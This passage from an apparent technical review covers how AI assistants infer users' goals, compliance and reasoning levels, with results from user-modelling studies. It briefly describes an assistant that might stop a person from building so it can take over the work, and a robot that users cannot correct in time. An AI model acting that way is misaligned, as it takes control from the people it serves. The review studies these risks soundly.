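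The remedy is to include the user's likely behaviour in the problem the assistant solves. When the transitions account for the acceptance probability and the user's own habits, the best plan for α below one half is to leave the user on the safe path. Dieckow and Murena state that advice planned this way can never leave the user worse off on average than no advice, but this requires the assistant to know how the user behaves. If it doesn't, it has to infer both the acceptance probability and the user's habits during the interaction.

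In a grid world where users were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others, the assistant that inferred users' behaviour did significantly better than one that always recommended the best route when users accepted 30 per cent of suggestions or fewer. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the user's behaviour from the start. In a separate test, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept its advice. When acceptance declined over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the most important moments. All these results come from simulated users in a toy environment.

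### Learning whether a person will go along

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea with people in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*. In their computer game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid where some squares are slippery and cause a fall. The robot can allow a move, block it, or make a different one. The person identifies slippery squares correctly 90 per cent of the time in clear air but only 40 per cent in fog, while the robot is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere. The robot should therefore intervene more readily in fog, but an intervention only helps if the person accepts it.

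The robot treats compliance as a coin toss with an unknown bias. It describes its uncertainty with beta distributions, which it updates by counting acceptances and refusals. If it starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, and the person then accepts three out of four interventions, it estimates the probability of acceptance as 4/6, or 0.67. It uses such estimates to simulate the outcomes of each possible intervention and chooses the one with the best average result.

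Natarajan and colleagues recruited 28 people to compare this adaptive robot with one that followed a fixed rule for intervening, and with a version of the adaptive robot designed to make the team do badly. They analysed results from 25 people, each of whom played two rounds with each kind of robot. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher. Of the 22 people who ranked the robots, 17 put the adaptive robot first, five put the rule-based robot first, and all put the version designed to do harm last.

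This comparison doesn't show how much the estimates of compliance contributed, because the rule-based robot looked only a few steps ahead, while the adaptive one searched much further and could change how it intervened. The researchers isolated the effect only in simulation, where the same search did worse without a model of the user. They also warn that their test of people's preferences had too little statistical power.

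### Reminders and direct advice

An assistant that knows why a user is struggling can choose what kind of help to give. In the T-maze in *More Than Irrational*, the assistant knows which arm is correct but not how forgetful the simulated user is. It can stay silent without penalty, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or suggest an action for a larger one.

The researchers split the decision in two. The program learned by trial and error which kind of help to give, using the posterior from its particle filter, and fixed rules supplied the content. A suggestion was always the best next action, and a reminder came from a list of sightings that met a hand-written criterion of importance. The help that the program gave varied with the user's decay rate:

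| Decay rate | What the assistant mostly did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Stayed silent |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Gave more reminders and suggestions |
| 0.9 and 1 | Suggested actions |

The timing of the reminders fits the model of memory. They came mainly near the end of an attempt, just before the user had to turn, which left the user little time to forget them.

The paper says the assistant switches to direct suggestions at high decay rates because users would forget a reminder at once. At a rate of 1, there may be a simpler reason. That user skips the room with the object and guesses, so there is no earlier sighting to remind them of. Suggestions also work well here partly because the simulated user accepts them whenever it is unsure, including when it has forgotten the object. The paper shows that the assistant's choices were sensible, but it doesn't report how much more the users earned than they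 would have with a simpler assistant.

The acceptance rule matters even for the choice in the contract example. In the user model of *Zero-Shot Assistance*, a person first picks an action, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion using their own estimate of how good each is. If the assistant suggested opening the Archive without saying why, a misinformed seeker with β at 2.5 for both steps would open it with probability 0.22, compared with 0.12 unprompted. The assistant in the example therefore offers a fact that corrects the seeker's belief instead of a bare suggestion.

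### How much to tell

Some help can be given in larger or smaller amounts. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) simulates a teacher that shows a learner how to get around a grid. The teacher first watches the learner in a simpler grid and infers what the learner is trying to reach and how far it can see. It then chooses one demonstration for a harder grid from a prepared set. For each demonstration, it predicts what every possible learner would believe after watching it and how well that learner would then do. It averages these results over its posterior and subtracts a penalty that rises with the demonstration's length.

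A learner that can see far needs only a short demonstration, or perhaps none, because it will find the objects by itself. Grislain and colleagues report that simulated learners did better with a teacher that accounted for differences between learners than with one that ignored these differences. The advantage grew when the teacher had a more accurate prior or had watched the learner for longer.

The best test of this question with people is a study of working memory in *Balancing the Mental Load*, a 2026 workshop paper by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel. They recruited 120 people online to play a game based on defusing a bomb, in which an assistant gave each person a sequence of wires to remember. The assistant had to decide how many wires to include, because the person would forget some if it gave too many and lack information if it gave too few. Each person played 12 rounds, with a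 timer and a shared cash prize putting them under pressure from the seventh round.

Each of three groups had 40 people. For the first group, the assistant added a wire after a correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. For the second, it used a POMDP in which the hidden state was how many wires the person could currently remember, from three to ten. The assistant earned 100 points for choosing exactly that number, lost 50 for choosing too many and lost 10 for choosing too few. In the model, which the researchers took from psychological research, capacity grew in the early rounds as people got used to the task, dropped when the pressure began, and fell again towards the end as they tired.

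For the third group, van Sinttruije and colleagues adjusted this model to pooled data from the first two. They call these data user-specific, but they tested the adjusted model on new people and did not fit a separate model to each person. Both POMDP assistants still adapted to each user during play by updating the probabilities of each capacity after every answer.

People made significantly fewer errors with either POMDP assistant than with the simple rule, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly. The adjusted model did not do significantly better than the general one. Users of the general model rated more rounds as moderately difficult than users of the simple rule did (185 out of 480, compared with 133), but the adjusted model did not reproduce this advantage. The researchers suggest that the general model may already have been broad enough for most people, or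 that the adjusted one fitted the earlier participants too closely. With 40 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

According to the researchers' regression, the chance of a correct answer with the simple rule fell from about 75 per cent in the first round to 34 per cent in the last. With the general POMDP, it rose from about 41 to 83 per cent. The simple rule's design causes some of that decline, because it starts with three wires and keeps adding more until people fail. The POMDP was also given roughly when the pressure would begin, and a simple rule with the same information might have closed part of the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using a better model of how capacity changes than for inferring each person's capacity.

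### Helping when there are too many goals to list

In these studies the assistant had to distinguish at most a modest number of user types. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know whether an assistance game could be solved when the user might want almost anything. They used a version of the block-building game Minecraft in which a person builds a house on a small plot. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it doesn't know which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person wants. Each correct change by either player earns one point, and each wrong change loses one.

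They first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to compare possible moves. If the network predicts a 70 per cent chance that a certain block belongs in a certain place, putting it there has an immediate expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

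These are the results with a simulated person and houses that did not appear in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most extra guidance | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The extra guidance for PPO included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might try to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. With a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work that the person would have done equally well.

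#### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant also needs a good model of how people build. The researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models against the recordings. The models that only tried to maximise reward, one of which approximates softmax choice, predicted people's actions poorly. These models had completed about 80 per cent of a house after three minutes, while the people had completed 25 per cent. A model that imitated the recordings predicted single actions well but had completed only 9 per cent by then, because its small errors added up. The most suitable model searched for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitation model's choices, and it completed 26 per cent.

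The assistants trained on reward-maximising models did worst when paired with simulated people they had not trained with. This is a reason for caution about inverse planning, which usually assumes that people's choices roughly follow a softmax rule. That assumption may be accurate enough to infer which of four exits someone is walking to, but not to predict how they will go about building a house.

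#### Sixteen people building houses

In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the human player at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

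This is some of the strongest evidence in the field, because the assistant helped real people with goals it had not encountered before. But the people could see the finished house as a transparent outline and had to copy it. They never changed their minds and had no false beliefs about where anything was. Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings, but the study didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained this way, because it is hard to judge whether one block or one step to the left was helpful.

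### Advising or acting for the user

AssistanceZero placed blocks without asking, but an assistant could instead suggest where the person might put them. *Zero-Shot Assistance* compares these two kinds of help, using simulated users whose preferences and biases the assistant has to infer during a single task.

One task was to plan a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half the simulated users had an *anchoring bias*, which made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, from the 18th interaction onwards, an assistant that only gave advice produced significantly better trips than assistants that learned the user's preferences and then planned for them. Before that it was at a disadvantage because it had to build the trip by advising the user, one change at a time. An assistant that could both give advice and change the plan directly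 was ahead from the eighth interaction.

The second task was to manage the stock of three products over 50 steps. Here some simulated users were too optimistic about demand and others too pessimistic. These are the average total rewards over 20 runs:

| Help given | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Acting for the user, but returning control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Acting for the user after watching ten of their decisions | 165.6 |
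| Both advising and acting | 175.0 |
| Advising only | 185.5 |
| Acting with full knowledge of what the user wants | 187.6 |

Advice alone nearly matched an assistant that knew the user's goals, but it required a decision from the user at every step. Acting was better if the user wanted to make fewer decisions. With no user input, acting on the prior was best, and from 19 decisions onwards, combining advice and action was best until the very end. Oddly, the combination earned less than advice alone over the whole task. An extra option could not hurt an assistant that planned perfectly with a correct model, so the loss probably comes from approximate planning or from errors in estimating what the user wanted.

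The researchers think advice did well mainly because the user can ignore bad advice from an assistant that has misjudged their preferences, whereas a bad action takes effect. Inferring biases also helped. In the day-trip task, assistants that assumed every user had the anchoring bias, or that none did, produced significantly worse trips after the 11th interaction.

Acting for the user can overcome a user's bias, but it takes control away from them when they disagree with the assistant. In the day-trip task, the combined assistant could add a distant sight that the user would have refused to consider. This counted as an improvement in the simulation because the researchers had specified what each user would enjoy. With a real person, the assistant might mistake a dislike of long walks for a bias and add the sight anyway.

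People may also object to losing control even when they do better as a result. In an earlier experiment on the frozen lake, Natarajan and colleagues used the same rule to decide when the robot intervened but varied what it did. The robot either blocked the person's move and let them choose another or made its own move instead, and it did each with or without an explanation. The 29 people whose results they analysed scored highest when the robot took over, but most ranked the robot that took over without explanation last. They most liked the robot that blocked a move and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve their scores. The researchers worry that people would eventually stop using a robot that always took over.

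How much control a user keeps therefore depends on how the assistant intervenes and whether the user can override or undo what it does. Advice leaves every action to the user. Blocking a move takes away one option, and replacing it also takes away the choice of what to do instead. In the frozen-lake game, the rule-based robot allowed a move if the person kept insisting on it, and in Minecraft people could break any block the assistant had placed. A user can't reverse an assistant's action this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file, so the assistant needs to be much surer of the user's goal before it acts.

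Advice is safe only if people reject bad suggestions. The simulated users in *Zero-Shot Assistance* usually did so because they compared each suggestion with their own plan before accepting it. In the studies that led to Microsoft's Office Assistant, real users often did not reject bad advice.

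## When the user is also modelling the assistant

The assistance POMDP treats the user's way of acting as fixed. But a user who knows that an assistant is watching can also choose actions to influence what the assistant thinks they want. For example, a user might type a contract's whole name into the search box, even though three letters would find it, so that the assistant knows which document they mean. An assistant that assumes its user is working alone would treat the extra letters as wasted effort.

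The actions such a user doesn't take are also evidence. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk to a goal and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. One route crosses the grass, and an equally good one keeps to the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who only wants to arrive takes either route half the time, while someone who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed then falls to one third if the robot assumes the person only wants to arrive, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching.

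A *pedagogic* user chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and a *pragmatic* assistant interprets the user's actions on that assumption. A *naive* assistant assumes that the user acts as if the assistant weren't there. A pragmatic assistant needs a model of what the user expects it to conclude, so it has to represent the user's beliefs about the assistant as well as about the world.

### Beliefs about beliefs

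Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define a model for such problems, the *interactive POMDP*. It describes the situation from one agent's point of view, and its hidden state has two parts:

is = (s, m)

Here s is the state of the physical world and m is a model of the other agent. The model can be just a list of how likely the other agent is to take each action. A more detailed model contains the other agent's current belief and its *frame*, which covers its possible actions and observations, its rewards, and its understanding of how the world works. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the belief and frame together a *type*. Unlike the fixed types used so far, this type changes as the other agent learns.

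To update its probabilities, the assistant uses each model to predict the user's action, then works out how the world would change, what the user would see, and how the user's belief would change. It weights each combination by how well it fits the assistant's own observations. Neither agent can directly observe or change the other's mental state, so the assistant can change what the user believes only by doing something the user can observe.

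The user's belief may include a model of the assistant, which contains a belief about the user, and so on without end. No computer can carry out this endless calculation exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a finite *reasoning level* and build the levels from the bottom up. Write Δ(X) for the set of all ways to assign probabilities to the members of X:

- **Level 0**: the user's belief covers only the physical world, so b₀ is in Δ(S). The user treats anything the assistant does as part of how the world behaves.
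- **Level 1**: the assistant assigns probabilities to states of the world and to models of level-0 users, so b₁ is in Δ(S × M₀). Nearly all the assistants described so far are at this level.
- **Level 2**: the user's belief covers the world and models of assistants up to level 1, so b₂ is in Δ(S × M₁).

A pragmatic assistant that models a level-2 user is therefore at level 3.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game to show what a level 0 agent misses. Two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random one. An agent that looks only one step ahead opens a door once it is 90 per cent sure where the tiger is.

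Suppose an agent hears two growls in a row from the left. If it is alone, it can be 97 per cent sure that the tiger is there. A level-0 agent treats its partner as noise that opens a door on 20 per cent of turns, so the tiger may have moved between the growls, and the agent can be only 95 per cent sure. A level-1 agent can work out that a partner who looks one step ahead and has heard only one growl is at most 85 per cent sure and will still be listening. The tiger therefore cannot have moved, and the agent can be 97 per cent sure. The level-0 agent also cannot learn over repeated games that its partner is patient, because the noise in its model never changes.

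If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. Pöppel and Kopp considered 192 combinations of goal and belief. With that many models, the agent would have to solve 192 POMDPs at level 1, about 37,000 at level 2 and about seven million at level 3.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to track beliefs by using a particle filter that samples beliefs at every level, much as the filter for the forgetful user samples memories within decay rates. However, the agent still has just as many possible plans to compare.

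### A ceiling on naive inference

In some problems a few levels are enough, and the calculation is short. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. They have already put one block on top of another. The person will place the third block and the robot the fourth. The person wants one of two shapes, which we can call wide and tall. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the column. The tall one needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the team a point and each wrong one loses a point:

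| Shape the person wants | Side, then side | Side, then top | Top, then side | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Tall | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A level-0 user places blocks as if the robot were not there. If they want the wide shape and choose perfectly, they always place the third block at the side. If they want the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, and a softmax choice rule gives each a probability of one half.

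The naive robot, at level 1, expects this user. Let b be its prior probability that the person wants the wide shape. When the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2, this gives a posterior of 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. A higher β cannot raise it, because the calculation already assumes that the user never makes a mistake. A block at the side is at most twice as likely under one goal as under the other, so it can at most double the odds, here from 1:4 to 1:2. In general, if k actions are equally good for the true goal, m are equally good for the other, and the observed action is in both sets, the odds of the true goal rise by at most a factor of m/k.

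This ceiling matters because the robot builds whichever shape it considers more likely. When b is below one third, 2b/(1 + b) is below one half, so if the person puts their block at the side, the robot puts the last one on top and finishes the tall shape. If they put it on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the user cannot correct it in time.

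The ceiling depends on how the designer lists the actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac count all placements at the side as one action, because the person doesn't care which way the shape faces. If the robot counted the four sides of the column separately, a user who wanted the tall shape would choose among five equally good placements, four of them at the side. A block at the side would then be weaker evidence, and the ceiling for a prior of 0.2 would drop from 0.33 to 0.24.

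### How the pragmatic reading removes it

The level-2 user is pedagogic. They know how the naive robot will update its posterior, and they choose the action that leads to the best result once it has responded. They also expect the robot to choose by softmax with a β of 1, so it sometimes takes the action that looks worse to it. With a prior of 0.2, the naive robot answers a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time. It answers a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. From the points in the table, the user can expect:

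| Shape the person wants | If they place the block at the side | If they place it on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The tie is now broken, because someone who wants the tall shape prefers to put their block on top. Putting it at the side would leave the robot less sure what they want and more likely to spoil the shape. Someone who wants the wide shape still prefers the side.

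The level-3 robot is pragmatic and uses this pedagogic user's choices as its action likelihood. If the user chooses perfectly, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape, so the posterior goes to 1 whatever the prior was (unless it was zero). With less consistent users the posterior is lower. Following the same procedure for a prior of 0.2 gives:

| User's β | Pragmatic robot's posterior for the wide shape |
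|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

The naive robot never gets above 0.33.

This depends on the user imagining a robot that makes mistakes. If the user expected the naive robot always to take the action that looked best to it, the user's options would all be tied again, because that robot builds the tall shape regardless. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference between the user's options shrinks, and the user has to choose more consistently for the pragmatic robot's posterior to reach one half. When the imagined robot's β is 1, the user's β has to be about 2.7. When the imagined robot's β is 10, the user's has to be about 545, and no real person is likely to choose that consistently.

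Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the rest of the task, under these conditions:

- For every goal, the pedagogic user's best actions are different from the best actions for all other goals. If one action is best for two goals, the robot can't tell them apart.
- Signalling is free. After the signal, the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
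- Both sides choose almost perfectly, and the user's β is large enough compared with that of the imagined robot.
- The user and the robot share the same prior, and the true goal is on the robot's list.

When the first two conditions hold, the robot needs no further levels or long-term plan for gathering information, because a single action is enough to identify the goal. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, far less than solving a nested POMDP.

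The condition that signalling takes no extra effort is restrictive. Typing a whole file name, for instance, takes extra keystrokes. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström studied the reverse case, in which a robot acts so that an observer can recognise its goal. In several standard planning problems, they found that plans with more recognisable goals were generally less efficient.

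### Expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching

Everything so far assumes that the user really is pedagogic. Suppose that one in five people want the wide shape and that both robots always take the action that looks best to them. The average points per shape are then:

| User | Naive robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot performs perfectly with a pedagogic user but does worse than the naive robot with a solitary user. A solitary user who wants the tall shape places their block at the side half the time, without intending it as a signal. The pragmatic robot interprets this placement as a request for the wide shape and ruins the tall one.

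Milli and Dragan prove that one part of this pattern holds in every game where user and robot share a reward. In their terms, a pedagogic user with a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a pedagogic user with a naive robot, which does at least as well as a solitary user with a naive robot, which does at least as well as a solitary user with a pragmatic robot. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic user, so replacing it with a naive one cannot help.
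2. The pedagogic user chooses with the naive robot in mind and, by assumption, does at least as well with it as the solitary user does.
3. The naive robot is by definition the best response to a solitary user, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help.

Reading a teacher as if they were acting alone is therefore never worse than reading someone who acts alone as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on records of 60 people recruited online for an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a grid to a goal, crossing tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or cost points. The robot had to infer from the person's path which of the eight possible combinations was right. In one condition, people only had to score points. In the other, they also earned what a later learner scored after seeing their path. People who were teaching tended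 to visit several safe colours and to loop around on safe tiles, which someone only trying to score points would have no reason to do.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the naive robot did with people who were. Unexpectedly, the naive robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where the users followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differ from that model.

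Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach did so in the way the model expects. The pedagogic model fit better than the solitary model for only 70.0 per cent of those people, while the solitary model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only scoring points. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70 per cent pedagogic users, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the naive robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that this simulation leaves out.

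Milli and Dragan point out that a model of the user can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring the goals behind them. They gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct an example with two types and three actions, where one model matches exactly how often each type took each action, yet a less accurate model identifies the types better.

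The prior in that example is wrong. It gives the two types equal probability, although one accounts for six of the nine cases, and the less accurate model's mistakes happen to offset this error. With a prior that matched the data, the more accurate model would also give better inferences. The example is a reason to check inferences separately from predictions, but not to prefer a model that predicts poorly.

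Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot, even with an inaccurate model of the user, responds more to what the user does and so gives them more control over the result. The block example supports them on this point. Anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by placing the third block in the right place, whereas people who want the wide shape can never get it from the naive robot, however well they understand how that robot works.

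The reply doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's proof, because Milli and Dragan compare results for users who behave in a given way, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider what users could achieve if they knew how the robot would respond. The average result is the better guide for a robot that someone uses once, but the user's control over the result becomes more important with daily use, because a person whose tall shape was ruined can learn to put the third block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation on the block example, so we don't know how quickly people would learn this.

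### Users who steer with their answers

People can also steer an assistant through the feedback they give it. In *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, Peltola, Celikok and colleagues (2018) studied a search system that shows one word at a time and asks whether it is relevant. A passive user considers only whether the word is relevant, while an active user also considers how their answer will affect what the system shows next. An active user looking for "violin" may say that "wood" is relevant because they expect that answer to lead to musical instruments.

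Peltola and colleagues model the active user as a planner who believes that the system takes every answer at face value. The user predicts how the system would update after a yes and after a no, then chooses between them by softmax, favouring the answer that should lead to more relevant words. If the user looks only one step ahead, the relevance of the word on the screen does not enter the calculation. The system infers what the user wants by inverting this model, so it is pragmatic in the same sense as the level-3 robot.

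The simulated users searched for one target among 100 words, answering 30 questions per search. When few words were relevant, active users did slightly better than passive ones even with a system that took their answers at face value. They did much better when the system allowed for their steering. But results were markedly worse when a passive user met a system that expected steering, because the system interpreted honest answers as strategic. The same mismatch caused harm in the block example.

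As a safeguard, Peltola and colleagues let the system learn from the user's answers how much weight to give each model. In simulations with either kind of user, this mixture did about as well as the right model for that user. Ten university researchers then searched for each of 20 words with up to 15 questions per word, and by the twelfth question their average score was significantly higher with the mixture than with the face-value system. Peltola and colleagues also ran the searches using relevance ratings that the same people had given beforehand. The scores were lower than in the live searches, which suggests that people did change their answers to steer the system.

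The study is small, and Peltola and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the mixture did better because it captured how people thought about the system. They ran no human trials of a system that used only the active model. Since a similar mixture did not help Milli and Dragan's robot, learning the weights is a sensible precaution but won't reliably solve the problem.

Steering can also go wrong when the user misunderstands the system. Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), simulate users who choose their feedback based on how they think it will change the system's posterior. In one test, the system looks for the option with the highest score and asks the user to rate options one by one. An exaggerated rating can move the system's best guess closer to the true best option than an accurate rating would. Users who understood the system got better results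 by exaggerating than by answering truthfully, even though the system took every rating at face value. Users who were wrong about what the system already assumed got worse results.

Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover those misinformed users, because its second step assumes that a user who tries to teach the naive robot does no worse than one who doesn't. Katt and Kaski found a similar problem in a simulated recommendation system. The system performed poorly when users labelled only the best and worst items they were shown, which seems a reasonable way to help, but random labelling worked well. The results are preliminary, and Katt and Kaski question how realistic their user models are.

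### Users who can overrule the assistant

A user's idea of the assistant may be much simpler than anything in a hierarchy of levels. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a user who sees what the assistant is about to do and can overrule it at some cost in effort. The user optimistically assumes that after this step the assistant will do whatever they themselves would do. This ends the chain of beliefs about beliefs, because the user only has to consider the present action. They overrule action a when

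V(b) − Q(b, a) > c

where V(b) is the value of the action they consider best, Q(b, a) is the value they give to the assistant's action, and c is the effort of taking over. Both values come from the user's own view of the task, which may be mistaken.

In one simulation, the assistant drives a user who has asked to go to a vegan restaurant. The direct route passes a doughnut shop. The user discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, by a factor of 1/(1 + γt) for a delay of t steps, so a nearby treat can become more attractive than a better meal further on. They take over the car when it gets close to the shop and regret it afterwards. A detour that avoids the shop takes two more steps. The assistant knows neither γ nor c and has to infer them from when the user takes over. For users with a high γ, it ended up doing the following:

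| Effort of taking over, c | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The user takes over whenever they disagree, and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The assistant takes the detour, and the user lets it |
| Above 0.4 | The assistant takes the direct route, and the user lets it |

In the middle case, it tried the direct route first, and the user overruled it. It then switched to the detour.

In a second simulation, the user wrongly thought that moving diagonally across a grid would very likely fail. The assistant inferred this within about ten steps and did better than either the user alone or an assistant that ignored the user's view. When Çelikok and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the assistant was wrong and the user right, the assistant learned from being overruled and did nearly as well as the user.

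In both simulations the user and the assistant could see the true state. When they can't, the user may refuse good help because the same evidence has convinced only the assistant. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that collects good rocks and can test them from a distance. The assistant knows the sensor is accurate, but the user thinks it is nearly useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor is 95 per cent accurate and the user believes it is 55 per cent accurate. If both start at even odds, one positive reading makes the assistant 95 per cent sure a rock is good, but the user needs 11 positive readings in a row to reach 90 per cent. Driving to the rock may be quicker than taking enough readings to persuade the user.

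Çelikok and colleagues took their models of impatience and misjudged risk from research on people, but all the users in their experiments were simulated. Real users might stop being optimistic about an assistant after overruling it a few times.

### Choosing a level

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent that reasons at too low a level may fail to predict anyone who reasons further than it does. Reasoning at too high a level can also cause errors. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Alon and colleagues, which modelled agents in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Agents that reasoned at high levels were better at detecting bluffs, but they also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour, which the study links to paranoia.

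An assistant usually shares its user's goals, so it has less reason to look for bluffs. It can still read too much into a user's actions, as the pragmatic robot does when a user acting alone makes an arbitrary choice and the robot takes it for a message.

One way to avoid committing to a level is to treat it as part of the user's hidden type. In the block example, let q be the robot's probability that the user is pedagogic. A user who wants the tall shape then places the third block at the side with probability (1 − q)/2, and with a prior of 0.2 the posterior for the wide shape after a block at the side is

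P(wide | side) = 1 / (3 − 2q)

The probability that the user wants the wide shape is one third when q, the probability that the user is teaching, is 0. It rises to one half when q is 0.5 and to 0.83 when q is 0.9. The robot should therefore build the wide shape only if it thinks the user is more likely than not to be teaching. It has to be more certain of this when the goal is less common. If the prior for the wide shape is 0.1, q must be above 0.78, and if the prior is 0.01, q must be above 0.98. A pragmatic assistant is most likely to go wrong when it takes an ordinary action as a signal for something that hardly anyone wants.

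The robot can learn q if it later finds out what the user wanted. Each time a user who wanted the tall shape puts the third block on top, the robot doubles its odds that the user is pedagogic, so three such cases raise q from 0.5 to 0.89. A user who wanted the wide shape would put the block on the side at either level, so those cases give no evidence about the level. Learning is also slow if users behave differently from one task to the next. Alon regards adapting the level to the other agent and the situation as an unsolved problem, and has proposed that an agent watch for signs that its model of the other agent has failed.

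It may be easier to help users understand the assistant than to work out how they reason about it. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this reason. In the block example, the robot could tell people to put the third block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. Anyone who followed that instruction would act like a pedagogic user without thinking about the robot's posterior.

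## Finding out that the model of the user is wrong

Suppose the designer of the office assistant had not thought of the misinformed contract seeker, and had given that type's prior to the informed one, which now has 0.7. When the user opens the Inbox, the prior times the likelihood is 0.083 for the informed seeker and 0.277 for the mail reader. The assistant therefore gives the mail reader a probability of 0.77, where it would have given 0.54 with all three types. If the user then searches, that probability drops to 0.49, but telling the user where the contract is has a reward of −1 for both types in its model, so the assistant stays silent however long a misinformed user searches the Inbox.

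An assistant can't detect a missing user type from the posterior. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the action, so the posterior probabilities add up to one even when every type fits badly. If one of two equally probable types gave the user's last few actions a probability of one in a thousand and the other gave them one in a million, the assistant would be 99.9 per cent sure of the first. The evidence of a bad fit is in the total, which an assistant normally discards after dividing by it. In the example, the total for opening the Inbox is 0.36 with two types and 0.51 with three. A designer can't tell which figure is right from one click, but can from the records of a few hundred users.

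A designer who notices the mismatch may still repair the wrong part of the model. The table assumes that real users are the original mixture of three types. It compares the full model with the one that lacks the misinformed seeker and with two repairs of it:

| Model | Opens the Inbox | Then searches | Mail reader, after the Inbox | Gives the hint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 | Yes, after a search |
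| Misinformed seeker left out | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.77 | Never |
| Left out, prior for mail readers raised to 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.88 | Never |
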